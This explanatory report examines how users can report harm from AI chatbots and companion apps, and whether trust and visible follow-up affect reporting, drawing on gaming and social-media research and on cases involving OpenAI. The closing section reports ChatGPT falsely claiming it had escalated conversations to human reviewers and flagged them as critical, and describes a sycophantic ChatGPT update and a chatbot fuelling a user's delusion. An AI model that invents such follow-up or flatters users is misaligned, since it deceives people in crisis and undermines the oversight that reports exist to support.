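# Reporting harm from AI products: whether trust in the developer and visible follow-up decide if users report

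## What a harm report is and where an AI user can send one

Many people use AI through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, or through companion apps such as Replika and CHAI, in which the software plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. These products sometimes give dangerous advice, turn abusive or encourage a user to self-harm. Their developers test them before release, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that real use can reveal failures that no test anticipated, and that some of these become known only when the people affected report them.

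A harm report is a message in which a user, or someone close to a user, says that an AI product produced something harmful or contributed to harm. A reporting channel is any way to send such a message, from a button in the app to a regulator's complaint page. Several other kinds of message look similar, and companies often collect them in the same place as harm reports.

The thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an AI answer mainly records whether the user liked the answer. Companies feed these ratings back into their models, sometimes with bad results. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT insincerely flattering, which OpenAI traced in part to a training signal that drew on thumbs ratings (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*). An answer can please a user and still do harm, so ratings are a poor substitute for harm reports.

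A bug report describes a technical fault so that engineers can reproduce and fix it. On Meta's user forum, for instance, the company's community manager MetaStoreHelp directed one user to report to the engineering team through "Submit a report" in the Meta AI app's help menu. Replika has one "Report a problem" button for both typos and hostile messages.

Security researchers disclose ways to defeat a product's safeguards, and these disclosures can matter even if nobody has been harmed. Anthropic has a separate form for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that repeatedly get past a model's safety measures. Its *Safeguards* index also lists separate pages for software vulnerabilities and for a bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws. Whistleblowers are employees who disclose what they have seen inside the company, often at some risk to their jobs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*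 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, treats whistleblower protection and "adverse event reporting", which means collecting reports of harms that arise in use, as separate instruments.

### Routes that lead to the developer

Suppose a mother looks at her fifteen-year-old son's phone and finds a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged him to hurt himself. Once he is safe, she wants to report it. She took no part in the conversation, and the evidence is in his account, so she needs his phone to retrieve it. Parental controls may not help her much. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a supervising parent sees up to ten topics from the past seven days, such as "Health and Well-being", but not the teenager's messages or Meta AI's replies.

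The quickest way for a user to report harm is to start with the thumbs-down under the answer. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's instructions as of July 2026, the user then taps "Select an issue", chooses "Safety or Legal concern" and follows the prompts. A user who stops after the thumbs-down has sent only a rating. Gemini works similarly. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, as of April 2026, the user clicks "Bad response" and can choose "Offensive / Unsafe" as the reason. Google attaches the conversation, and specially trained teams review it. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the sender's account. This would make a later reply difficult, and Google does not promise one. The sender has to sign in, and a pupil with a school account cannot add comments or attachments.

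The other developers give less detail. Meta's October 2026 instructions for Meta AI mention Like and Dislike buttons but no further step for safety problems. In the usage policy clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, Anthropic invites users to report harmful outputs by email or with the thumbs-down button. An older Anthropic help page, *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content* (2024), said that thumbs-down reports went to the Trust and Safety team. As of August 2026, Replika users tap the message, choose "Report a problem" and can add a few words, such as "hostile message" or "Replika ignores me", which are the company's own examples. The report goes to Replika's team, and the company promises general improvement but does not promise the sender a reply.

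A web form takes the mother more effort but lets her explain more. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Report Content* form has room for links, an explanation and, if she thinks the content is illegal, the specific law. She has to attest that what she writes is truthful and complete, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. She could strengthen the report with a shared link, which lets other people open a copy of the chat, but she would have to create it from her son's account. Anyone can report a shared conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*

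The form fits her case awkwardly because it is suited to content that one person made and another came across. OpenAI promises to notify "the content owner" of any action it takes, but here the model wrote the harmful words, and the only person who could count as the owner is her son. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), last updated on 4 May, lists measures that also suit content made by other people: the company may restrict accounts, issue warnings, stop people sharing content, block search results, hide customised versions of ChatGPT or remove forum posts. These examples do not include changing how the model answers a distressed teenager, which is presumably what the mother wants. OpenAI does mention a Model Quality team that may review reported content and apply filters, but the stated purpose is to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources.

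As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* directs people who want content removed or restricted to a form. It gives people with "safety issues" an email address and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem, which would be hard for a parent to provide if the harmful answer came after weeks of conversation. The page contains no promise of a reply. Meta splits reports by the kind of content. As of December 2026, it had one form for a source or link that Meta AI used in an answer, and separate instructions for posted prompts and replies. When a photo or video violates the privacy of a child aged 13 to 17, Meta expects the teenager to make the request, unless he or she is physically or mentally unable to. A parent reporting on a teenager's behalf could run into that rule, although it covers images and not conversations.

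The follow-up that senders can see varies more than the reporting buttons do. Visible follow-up is anything the reporter or the public can see after a report: a receipt, a status, a decision, a fix or published totals. OpenAI promises a receipt to people who use its form and says it will tell them "as appropriate" whether it took enforcement action. However, one test account that sent 20 reports in September 2025 got a single reply in two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Facebook offers fuller follow-up for some reports. Someone who reports a faked intimate image there can check the report's status in a private Support Inbox, according to Meta's *How to report deepfake intimate imagery*.

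Many people would think of customer support first, since they already use it for lost passwords. The message contains whatever the mother types or attaches, and software may process it before any person sees it. Meta (2026) has built an AI assistant into Facebook and Instagram that handles password resets and reports of scams and problematic content, and typically responds in under five seconds. No other route is likely to get her a faster answer, but a quick automated reply is little indication of whether a person will look at the conversation. At OpenAI, a user whose error message pointed to the help centre could not find a form there, and a reply in the forum thread *Just trying to help report errors* explained that users reach support through a chat widget in the corner of the page.

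Small companies may have no one assigned to read harm reports. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that the companion apps Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation.

### Routes that lead elsewhere

Apple and Google run the stores that distribute most phone apps, and both let customers review an app or complain about it. Store staff can act on the app as a whole, for example on its age rating. That might matter to the mother if her son was using CHAI, which admits only adults. As of November 2026, CHAI's *Safety Center* lists the app's 18+ rating in both stores among its protections. The store has no copy of the conversation, so its staff must rely on her description and screenshots. The app's maker may reply to a public review, but she will seldom learn the outcome of a private complaint.

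She can also write to a regulator. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general take complaints from consumers. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions, and that California's attorney general told OpenAI he had "serious concerns". Officials read whatever she has saved and sent them. Such agencies mostly use complaints to spot patterns and choose cases, so she may get an acknowledgement and hear nothing more. Australians have a more direct path. CHAI tells them they can complain to eSafety if they have reported a serious safety issue and believe the company has not resolved it properly. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 1119, a 2026 bill, describes a public mechanism through which consumers would send complaints about companion chatbots to the attorney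 general.

Independent incident databases collect cases so that researchers and developers can learn from them. Sidhu and colleagues name two that accept public submissions, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. A third, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, finds its cases in reputable news media. Editors and researchers read the entries, and the result the mother would see is a published record. These databases cannot change the product, however. AIAAIC also defines an incident as an event "that becomes public", so a conversation on a teenager's phone may not qualify until someone has written about it.

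A public post can bring that about. It shares her account and screenshots but reduces her son's privacy, and anyone who comes across it can read it, including journalists. The developer's staff may reply, as Meta's community manager did on the company's forum, but they may only direct her to another channel. If a newspaper covers the story, the case can also end up in databases that track press coverage.

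A lawsuit is the slowest route and usually the most expensive. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive in 2025, and a Florida mother whose teenage son died by suicide brought a wrongful-death suit against the companion app Character.AI, as Fortune reported. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute on companion chatbots has let users harmed by a violation seek at least $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. The mother's lawyer reads her evidence first, then the company's lawyers, then perhaps a judge. A court can also order the company to hand over its own records, which she could never attach to a form. The lawsuit obliges the company to respond, if only to contest the claim.

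### When an incident is serious

How urgently these readers treat the mother's report depends partly on whether the event counts as serious. Here, a serious incident is an event in which an AI product contributed to death, injury, severe psychological harm or a comparable loss. Laws and databases define the term differently, as Sidhu and colleagues show by comparing their definitions.

The European Union's AI Act covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the boy injured himself badly after the conversation, the incident could qualify. If he read the messages, felt frightened and put the phone down, it probably would not, because the definition covers only harm that has happened. The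 AI Incident Database would accept both versions, since it records alleged harm and "near harm".

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, would probably exclude both. Its "critical safety incidents" are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, where death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk
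- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

The definitions differ mainly because they serve different purposes. A legal definition sets what a company must report and what it may be liable for, so lawmakers have a reason to keep it narrow and tied to the danger they have in mind. People who build databases want to learn from cases that nearly went wrong, so they use broader definitions. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open question. If one model gives the same encouragement to a hundred teenagers, that could be one incident or a hundred. Anyone measuring the reporting rate, the share of harmful events that someone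 reports, must first decide what to count.

People hold four main views about how discoveries like the mother's should reach someone who can act. Some researchers, drawing on work with video-game players, think that whether people report depends on whether they trust the developer's competence and motives and can see that reports lead to action. Others put access first, since people won't use a channel they can't find or understand, however much they trust the company. Advocates of outside reporting want harm reports to go to a regulator or another independent body, because the developer has an interest in how its own product looks. Others want software to scan conversations for signs of harm instead of waiting for reports, because many people who are harmed will never tell anyone.

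## What players say makes a report worth filing

The idea that trust decides whether people report comes largely from research on online games, where reporting is a routine part of play. A match often groups strangers for about half an hour, and some of them insult the others, cheat or lose on purpose. Players call this toxic behaviour, and most online games give them a button to report it. Staff, software or occasionally other players then decide whether to mute, suspend or ban the reported player.

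In *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026) of the University of British Columbia asked players what they expect from that button. They surveyed 98 people and interviewed 19. They found the survey respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the interviewees through a university listing. Most people in both groups had played games for more than ten years, and all had used a reporting system. The interviewees were 24 on average and talked mainly about team games such as League of Legends, Overwatch and Valorant.

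### Belief, worth and effort

Yin and colleagues interpreted the answers with expectancy-value theory, which researchers have mostly used to explain why pupils work at some tasks and neglect others. In this theory, a person's motivation to do something depends on how much they want the result and on their expectancy, or belief that the action will produce it. People can value a task because they enjoy it, expect it to be useful later or care about doing it well. The time, effort and unpleasant feelings it involves reduce that value.

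The researchers fitted no formula to their data, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a player values getting an abusive opponent banned at 10 points, and opening the menu and choosing a reason takes 1 point of effort. If she thinks a report has a 30% chance of leading to a ban, it is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 points to her, and she files it. If she thinks the chance is only 5%, it is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 points, and she doesn't. Trust in the developer matters because it raises or lowers her estimate of that chance.

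Effort matters too. If she had to fill in a web form that took 4 points of effort, a 30% chance would leave her at −1. She may also get some satisfaction from reporting, whatever happens next. If pressing the button gives her 1 point of satisfaction, she reports even at a 5% chance, because 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5.

Expectancy means something slightly different here from what it means in a classroom. A pupil who expects to fail an exam usually doubts her own ability, while a player who expects nothing from a report knows she can file it but doubts that other people will act on it. She can't see whether they do, so she judges by the company's record, the other players and any message she gets back. This is why Yin and colleagues gave trust such a large role.

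The researchers wrote the survey questions first and settled on the theory while analysing the answers, so a good fit between the theory and the answers is weaker support for the theory than it would be if they had made predictions in advance.

### What players want from a report

Most interviewees wanted both to get back at someone who had spoiled their game and to make the game better for everyone. A 38-year-old Dota 2 player described "a sense of catharsis in hitting the button". A League of Legends player said that people look for someone to blame after a loss, and admitted that this wasn't really rational, since players rarely meet the same stranger twice. A 23-year-old woman reported sexist comments so that the next girl who joined would not have to hear them.

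Some interviewees also admitted to reporting players who didn't deserve it. One used to report people for fun after losing, and another had reported players who were just having a bad day. The number of reports in a game is therefore a poor measure of harm.

Survey respondents rated possible motives from 1 (not a motivation at all) to 5 (a strong motivation) and rated their agreement with other statements on a similar scale. The standard deviation measures how much their answers varied.

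| What respondents rated | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: preventing future toxic behaviour | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Motive: a better game for everyone | 4.59 | 0.82 |
| Motive: avoiding bad behaviour in their own future games | 4.43 | 0.85 |
| Motive: holding players accountable | 4.36 | 0.94 |
| Motive: a player's duty to uphold standards | 3.69 | 1.20 |
| Motive: self-satisfaction or closure | 3.10 | 1.40 |
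| Reports typically lead to the consequences they expect | 3.32 | 0.88 |
| They are typically satisfied with the outcomes | 3.39 | 1.02 |
| They want to keep reporting even if outcomes sometimes disappoint | 3.93 | 0.96 |
| It matters to know whether the player faced punishment | 3.69 | 1.05 |
| They would want to know why a player escaped punishment | 3.79 | 1.15 |

Preventing future toxicity came first and closure came last, although respondents disagreed most about closure. The real gap may be smaller. Yin and colleagues suspect that people exaggerated their unselfish reasons and downplayed revenge, and the interviewees did talk quite freely about venting.

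Players weren't sure that reporting served either motive. Several pointed out that a banned player can open a new account within minutes, so the person can carry on despite the punishment. Others doubted that a ban changes anyone's attitude, though one had a friend who became easier to play with after a ban forced him to turn off team chat. Someone can therefore believe that the company reads every report and still expect reporting to do little good.

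### Developer reputation

Interviewees often judged a reporting system by what they already thought of the company behind it. The Dota 2 player trusted Valve, the game's developer, as "a company that does things the right way", and thought this extended to everything about how it manages its games. He had not inspected the reporting system, but assumed that a company that had treated players well elsewhere would also handle their reports well.

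A 20-year-old who played the mobile game Golf Battle reasoned the same way but reached the opposite conclusion. She believed its developer cared more about in-app purchases and quick profits than about making a game that would last. "You don't expect anything from the developer," she said, and she thought the developer expected nothing from the players either.

The League of Legends player thought that Riot Games, the developer, could have dealt with toxicity long ago but had neglected it until it was too late. He no longer trusted Riot to punish the right people or to choose the right punishments. Others suspected a financial motive, since toxic players are customers and banning them costs money. They kept playing anyway, so a poor opinion of a developer evidently doesn't drive everyone away from its product.

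Reputation also changes with experience. One player's trust rose when she saw people on Reddit and Discord complaining about their own bans, which showed that somebody was enforcing the rules. The Dota 2 player had watched Counter-Strike, another Valve game, become much more pleasant over the years. Yin and colleagues found that the influence goes both ways, because players who see reports handled badly also come to think less of the company. This makes it hard to tell from interviews whether reputation or visible follow-up comes first.

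### Openness about outcomes

Some games send a short message when a player's report has led to a punishment. A 30-year-old interviewee said that many people find this satisfying. The 23-year-old who reported sexist comments felt that "they don't take it seriously" if no notification came. She had no way to tell whether the company had read her report and found too little evidence or had never opened it.

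A message can also be too vague to help. The League of Legends player had received notices that didn't say what the punishment was, and he suspected they were "a very placebo type of thing". A 19-year-old suggested that companies keep their rules unclear on purpose so they can defend any decision. Players who can't see how a decision was made tend to explain it by what they already believe about the company.

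Survey respondents wanted to know whether the person they reported had been punished (3.69) and, if not, why not (3.79). The difference is too small to rank the two wishes, but the second takes a company much more work to meet. A company can send punishment notices automatically, but to explain a decision not to punish, it has to set out what the reviewer looked at and why that didn't justify punishment.

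Interviewees also cared who reviewed their reports. They generally trusted human reviewers more than AI because they thought people were better at understanding what had happened in a match. Some disagreed because people make mistakes too, and because they thought no human team could get through the number of reports a large game receives.

Yin and colleagues propose letting players follow a report from the queue to the final decision and giving them a reason for that decision. They also warn that if a company reveals exactly which words its software catches, offenders can evade it by changing a letter, and that naming punished players could start witch hunts. Published totals and anonymous summaries avoid both problems, but they don't tell a particular player what happened to her report. The ADL, an American anti-hate organisation, advises game companies to thank each reporter automatically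 and later tell them what action the team took. This recommendation isn't evidence that more people report when companies follow it.

Punished players value openness too. Ma, Li and Kou (2023), in *Transparency, Fairness, and Coping*, surveyed 291 players about punishments in online games. Players who received an explanation thought the process was fairer and more transparent, and the explanation affected their sense of fairness more than the type of punishment did. Players who file reports might respond to explanations in the same way, but the survey covered only being punished.

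### Community alignment

Players also disagreed about what a report is supposed to do. A 29-year-old League of Legends and Overwatch player expected that if he reported someone who broke the rules, the system would punish them. If that doesn't happen, he said, "maybe there's something wrong with the system". The Dota 2 player saw each report as "creating a paper trail" that would make the company more likely to notice if the same person caused trouble again.

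Suppose both men report the same player and nothing happens. The first concludes that the system has failed, while the second assumes that his report is on file and will count later. A developer could therefore lose one player's trust by treating him in a way that another finds reasonable. More openness might not fix this, because a "no action this time" message would reassure the second man but confirm the first man's suspicion.

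Every interviewee believed that a company is more likely to act when several people report the same player, so their confidence in reporting depended on other players as well as on the developer. An Overwatch player worried that if nobody else reports, "nothing is gonna happen". Others worried that people report for the wrong reasons. The League of Legends player called reporting "kind of a joke", because a few friends could gang up on someone without any real evidence.

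*Flag and flaggability in automated moderation* (Kou and Gui, 2021) had earlier found a similar mismatch in League of Legends. The report button is meant to identify toxic behaviour, but players used it in starkly different ways, which according to Yin and colleagues included venting frustration and coordinating reports against chosen targets. A company that knows this has good reason not to act on a single report, but that caution frustrates players who expect a report to trigger action.

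### Players who report without much faith

Yin and colleagues note that almost all of their participants kept using reporting systems they distrusted, so trust did not decide whether these players reported. Survey respondents agreed only slightly that their reports lead to the consequences they expect (3.32), but they agreed more firmly that they wanted to keep reporting even if the outcomes did not always match their expectations (3.93).

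Some interviewees were willing to report even though they doubted it would achieve anything. The woman who reported sexist comments said of reporting, "I feel like it just doesn't work", but also said that if a game offered her a text box, she would write until she ran out of characters. A 20-year-old Fortnite player had learned "to not expect anything" from her reports, but felt a responsibility to make them in case a younger girl met the same people.

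Expectancy-value theory can explain both women. They care a lot about protecting others, and reporting takes them little effort, so even a faint hope that a report will help is enough for them to file one. Some players also feel relief or a sense of having done their duty as soon as they press the button, whatever the company does next. The two women are evidence against the stronger claim that low trust is enough to stop people reporting.

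Trust may matter more when reporting takes more effort. In the illustration, where the ban is worth 10 points and reporting takes 1 point of effort, the player breaks even if she believes reporting has a 10% chance of success. If reporting takes 4 points of effort, she must believe the chance is 40%. The Overwatch player said that she would report almost no one if she had to go to a website or fill in a form. The survey is less clear on effort than the interviews. Respondents gave an average of 2.84, close to the middle of the scale, to the statement that reporting takes a great deal of effort.

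There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the 3.93. The statement refers to outcomes that do "not always" match expectations, which describes occasional disappointment, so someone could agree with it and still give up after twenty reports with no reply. Yin and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the survey, which they meant as an exploratory first step. They also did not check whether the respondents with the least belief in reporting were the least willing to continue, which would test the role of trust most directly.

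The answers are also self-reported from memory, with no record of how often anyone reported. The study recruited only people with experience of reporting systems, so it includes no one who had never reported. People who tried once and gave up may also be scarce, since those with strong views on reporting were probably keener to volunteer. The 3.93 is good evidence that people who already report will tolerate some disappointment, but it can't show whether distrust keeps others from starting.

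Kowert and Cook (2022), in *The toxicity of our (Sim) Cities*, did question some people who had never reported. Of the 377 players in their survey, 85.4% had used reporting tools, although on average they rated the tools at only 2.81 on a scale from 1 (very ineffective) to 6 (very effective). Another 47 players had never used them, and these could choose more than one reason:

- 22 said there were no trolls in the games they played.
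- 13 said their games had no reporting function.
- 8 said the tools were ineffective.
- 4 did not know how to use them.
- 3 said other players abused them too heavily.
- 11 gave some other reason, most commonly that they didn't care whether toxicity occurred.

Doubts about effectiveness therefore explain only a small part of why these people had never reported. Having no tool, or not knowing how to use one, came up more often. But 47 people is a small group, and the question was whether someone had ever reported, so a player who reported once in ten years counts the same as one who reports every week. Distrust could still reduce how often people report without affecting these figures.

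Kowert and Cook also found that players who identified more strongly as gamers were more likely to have reported. This fits what players said about community in the later interviews, since people who feel a place is theirs have more reason to look after it.

### The Tribunal

Riot Games once let experienced League of Legends players decide many reports by voting on whether to punish the person reported. This system, the Tribunal, began in North America and Western Europe in May 2011 and in South Korea in November 2012.

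Players filed reports after matches, each under a category such as verbal abuse or deliberately helping the enemy. Once a player had been reported hundreds of times, Riot's software picked up to five of the reported matches at random and combined them into a case. Reviewers saw the chat logs, the scores, and the reporters' reasons and comments, but no names. They voted to punish or pardon, and the majority decided. Reviewers could later look up the verdict and see whether the majority had been ordinary, strong or overwhelming (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014, *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*).

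This was more openness than most games offer, but the information went to the reviewers, who had not necessarily filed any of the reports. A player who filed a report after a match did not automatically learn more than before.

The Tribunal's records also show how far players agree about toxic behaviour. In *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015) collected nearly 11 million reports about 1.46 million players. Reviewers pardoned the accused in 19.1% of North American cases, 15.0% of Korean cases and 14.0% of Western European cases. These rates are high, given that each accused player had received hundreds of reports. The rate reached 26.1% for spamming in Korea. Kwak and colleagues conclude that reporters and reviewers often disagreed about what was toxic. Some pardons may also reflect which matches the software selected.

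Decisions also differed by region, even though the game and the categories were the same. Korean reviewers pardoned 17.1% of reports about offensive language and verbal abuse, compared with 9.7% in Western Europe. But they were stricter about players who helped the enemy or died on purpose, voting to punish by an overwhelming majority in 48% of those cases, compared with 24% in Western Europe. A developer that wants its decisions to match its community's expectations may find that those expectations vary between communities within its user base.

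In the records, the odds that opponents would report a player who was helping them win were about 16 times higher when someone mentioned reporting in a chat that both teams could read. This finding has little to do with trust, because asking for a report changed neither Riot's reputation nor the follow-up anyone could expect. However, players may well have asked more often when the behaviour was especially blatant.

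Forum posts by League of Legends players, who played under the Tribunal, were more favourable to it than posts by Dota 2 players, whose game had no such system. Johansson, Verhagen and Kou (2015), in *I Am Being Watched By The Tribunal*, sorted posts from both games' official forums. Most took no clear side, but among those that did, 165 League posts were favourable and 92 unfavourable, compared with 44 favourable and 80 unfavourable Dota 2 posts.

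Johansson and colleagues interpret this as a difference between system trust (confidence in an institution that enforces rules) and personal trust (confidence in other people). They argue that League players relied more on the system and Dota 2 players more on one another. The researchers acknowledge that the posts can't establish whether the Tribunal made players trust it, since people who disliked being monitored may have chosen Dota 2. The posts were also a convenience sample, and players who write on forums may differ from those who don't.

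Even the most hostile League posters seemed to accept that about 90% of the Tribunal's bans were right, and they argued about the other 10%. Some also thought Riot was being lazy by handing the judging to its customers. Greater openness gave players more information when they argued about mistakes, but it did not settle whether Riot or its players should do the judging.

### Flagging on social media

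Social media is a useful comparison because its users can report things that have nothing to do with winning or losing. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had flagged at least one post in the past month. Flagging means reporting a post or an account to the platform. Most participants belonged to marginalised groups, whom the researchers sought out because they face more abuse online.

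Many described flagging as a duty. More than half thought every user should do it, and one compared it to picking up plastic bottles in the street, because a single person can't clean up the environment but everyone should do their part. Several also called flagging a right. These motives resemble the gamers' wish to protect the next player, and they don't depend much on what happens to any one report.

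YouTube thanked users for a flag and told them nothing more, while Facebook listed past flags in its Support Inbox. One student wanted Facebook to send an ordinary notification that took her straight to the update, so that she didn't have to remember to visit a separate page. Several participants wanted something like parcel tracking, with a receipt, the current stage of the review and a final decision.

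Without such information, people guessed. When a post no longer appeared in their own feeds, three assumed that the platform had removed it. Another suspected that Twitter was only hiding the flagged account from her. A missing update can therefore lead people to trust a platform too much or too little.

Several participants said that having their flags ignored made them less likely to flag in future. One said they now "have to pick and choose" because so many of their flags had no effect. Two complained of empty promises after platforms acknowledged their flags but left the posts up for weeks. Others kept flagging even when they never learned the outcome. A professor thought that flagging might only be making her feel better, but she continued because it might also protect someone from dangerous information.

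These interviews are not fully independent support for the games study, because Yin and colleagues adapted some of their survey questions from Zhang and colleagues, including ones on whether reporting is a collective duty or an individual right. Some of the same themes were therefore bound to come up. Zhang and colleagues also interviewed only people who had recently flagged something.

They did, however, record a case where low expectancy stopped someone from reporting. The student who wanted better notifications had seen a post claiming that a sexual assault victim was lying. She believed the victim and thought the post should come down, but she did not flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. She still flagged other posts, but not harms she thought the platform's staff would fail to recognise as harm.

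## The case that trust decides reporting for AI products too

A player can report an abusive opponent from a menu in a few seconds. The mother who found the dangerous conversation on her son's phone has to copy the messages, explain them to strangers and go over something painful again. In the earlier illustration, when the effort of reporting rose from 1 point to 4, the chance of success a player needed before reporting was worthwhile rose from 10% to 40%. If AI users think the same way, trust in the developer should matter more to them than it does to players.

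But a parent probably cares far more about the outcome than a player cares about a ban. If protecting other children is worth 40 points to her, a 10% chance is again enough, even if reporting takes 4 points of effort. So we can't settle the question from the theory alone.

Developers seldom respond to harm reports in a way the sender can see. Users learn this from experience or from one another, then stop reporting or complain to someone else. Of the three things that shaped players' belief in reporting, the case for trust relies mainly on developer reputation and openness about outcomes. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI.

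### What people hear after they report

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI follows up on reports. On 16 September 2025 its researchers posed as Mimi, a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily answer, they sometimes said the request was for a presentation. The next day they chose the 20 most harmful answers, which included fictional suicide notes and extreme diet plans. They reported each one separately through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union, where the law requires many online services to answer such reports.

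The researchers then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. The only reply came a week after the reports and did not identify which of the 20 it was answering. According to CCDH, it also did not address ChatGPT's harmful answers, promise any change to the model or explain what Mimi could do next.

The test used one account at one company, and 20 reports in a day from the same address may have looked like duplicates. OpenAI's staff could have read and acted on every report without writing back. But a real 13-year-old would have had no way of knowing that, so the test is still good evidence of how little a reporter could see.

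Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, had a real emergency to report. In May 2025 he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. His delusion ended after he described his findings to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true close to 0%.

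Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, describes what happened when Brooks reported this. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience" and offered the full record. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply that explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

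Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email. He called it "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked support to pass it to the Trust and Safety team or the legal team. In the next reply, OpenAI's staff explained that chatbots sometimes make things up and encouraged him to mark problematic answers with the thumbs-down button, which was built mainly for opinions on quality. He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but the response again did not address the details.

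In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Brooks's lawyers add that a support agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". So OpenAI did not ignore him altogether, but after several emails he still had no sign that his report had reached anyone who could change the product. Adler has some sympathy for the company, because many support staff are not equipped to help users in crisis and OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions.

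A sender can also learn very little from a prompt and sympathetic reply. On 13 November 2025 a woman who uses the name Jane Doe in court wrote to OpenAI to say that her ex-boyfriend was stalking her. She said he had used ChatGPT to produce a "psychological analysis" of her and had sent it to her family, friends and managers. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and preserve his data.

OpenAI's support team replied the next day in an email attached as an exhibit to *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026). The team called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised a careful review, but said that OpenAI could not discuss action against a particular user "for privacy reasons". Her lawyers allege in *Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2026) that the company never followed up and did nothing to restrict his account. Police arrested him in January 2026, after he sent her threats.

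According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. OpenAI may have been referring to the man's imminent release or the threatened lawsuit, but its support staff had answered Doe's report almost five months earlier.

Doe's case also shows a limit on openness, because a company that tells one person what it did to another person's account reveals private information. OpenAI could still have told her when the review was over without saying what it had decided. The privacy argument is much weaker for someone like Brooks, who was reporting what the model had written to him.

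Some users of companion apps describe more hostile treatment. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) draws on interviews in November 2025 with 20 adults who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. The researchers recruited them through Reddit communities about AI companionship and did not pay them. A few participants said they met deflection, blame or silence when they tried to report harmful experiences.

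One participant received a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that the participant had probably tried to get around the app's safeguards. Another had a Nomi companion that kept introducing a sexual fetish. This participant tried support and every trick on the Reddit forums, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks. The participant, who had encountered harmful behaviour on several platforms, also said that when people raised problems on forums, a lead developer suggested they had prompted the behaviour themselves. "They delete the negative posts," the participant added.

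A third participant had filed a disability discrimination complaint with OpenAI about a safeguard and heard nothing for more than a month. ChatGPT had changed its tone when the participant expressed a feeling, which felt like a punishment. People who report harm may therefore want opposite things from a company, and fixing one person's problem could lead another to complain.

"A few" out of 20 can't be turned into a rate. The interviewers asked mainly about why people used companions and how their attachments changed, so other participants may have reported something without mentioning it in the interview. Eom and colleagues also chose not to verify the accounts, and the study doesn't include the companies' side of these exchanges.

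### Follow-up that the chatbot invented

Before he wrote to support, Brooks tried to report the harm through ChatGPT itself. He typed that OpenAI needed to know about it immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and that the conversation would be "logged, reviewed, and taken seriously". When Brooks pressed it, ChatGPT claimed that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also flagged the conversation manually.

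A few hours later he asked for the "status of self report". ChatGPT answered that the session had produced "multiple critical flags" and that a person would review it as "a high-severity incident".

None of this was true. ChatGPT cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether OpenAI's software has flagged one. Adler did find that the company's safety tools flagged many of ChatGPT's messages when he ran them on the transcripts. Although he had worked at OpenAI for four years, he found the claims convincing enough to ask whether the company had added the function since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

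Other users received such assurances too. In one of the consumer complaints published in Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'*, a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania wrote that in April 2025 ChatGPT claimed it had escalated a problem to human support and was contacting support every hour. The user waited for help with dangerously high blood pressure. ChatGPT later said it had contacted nobody. Adler mentions another user in crisis, who died that April and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

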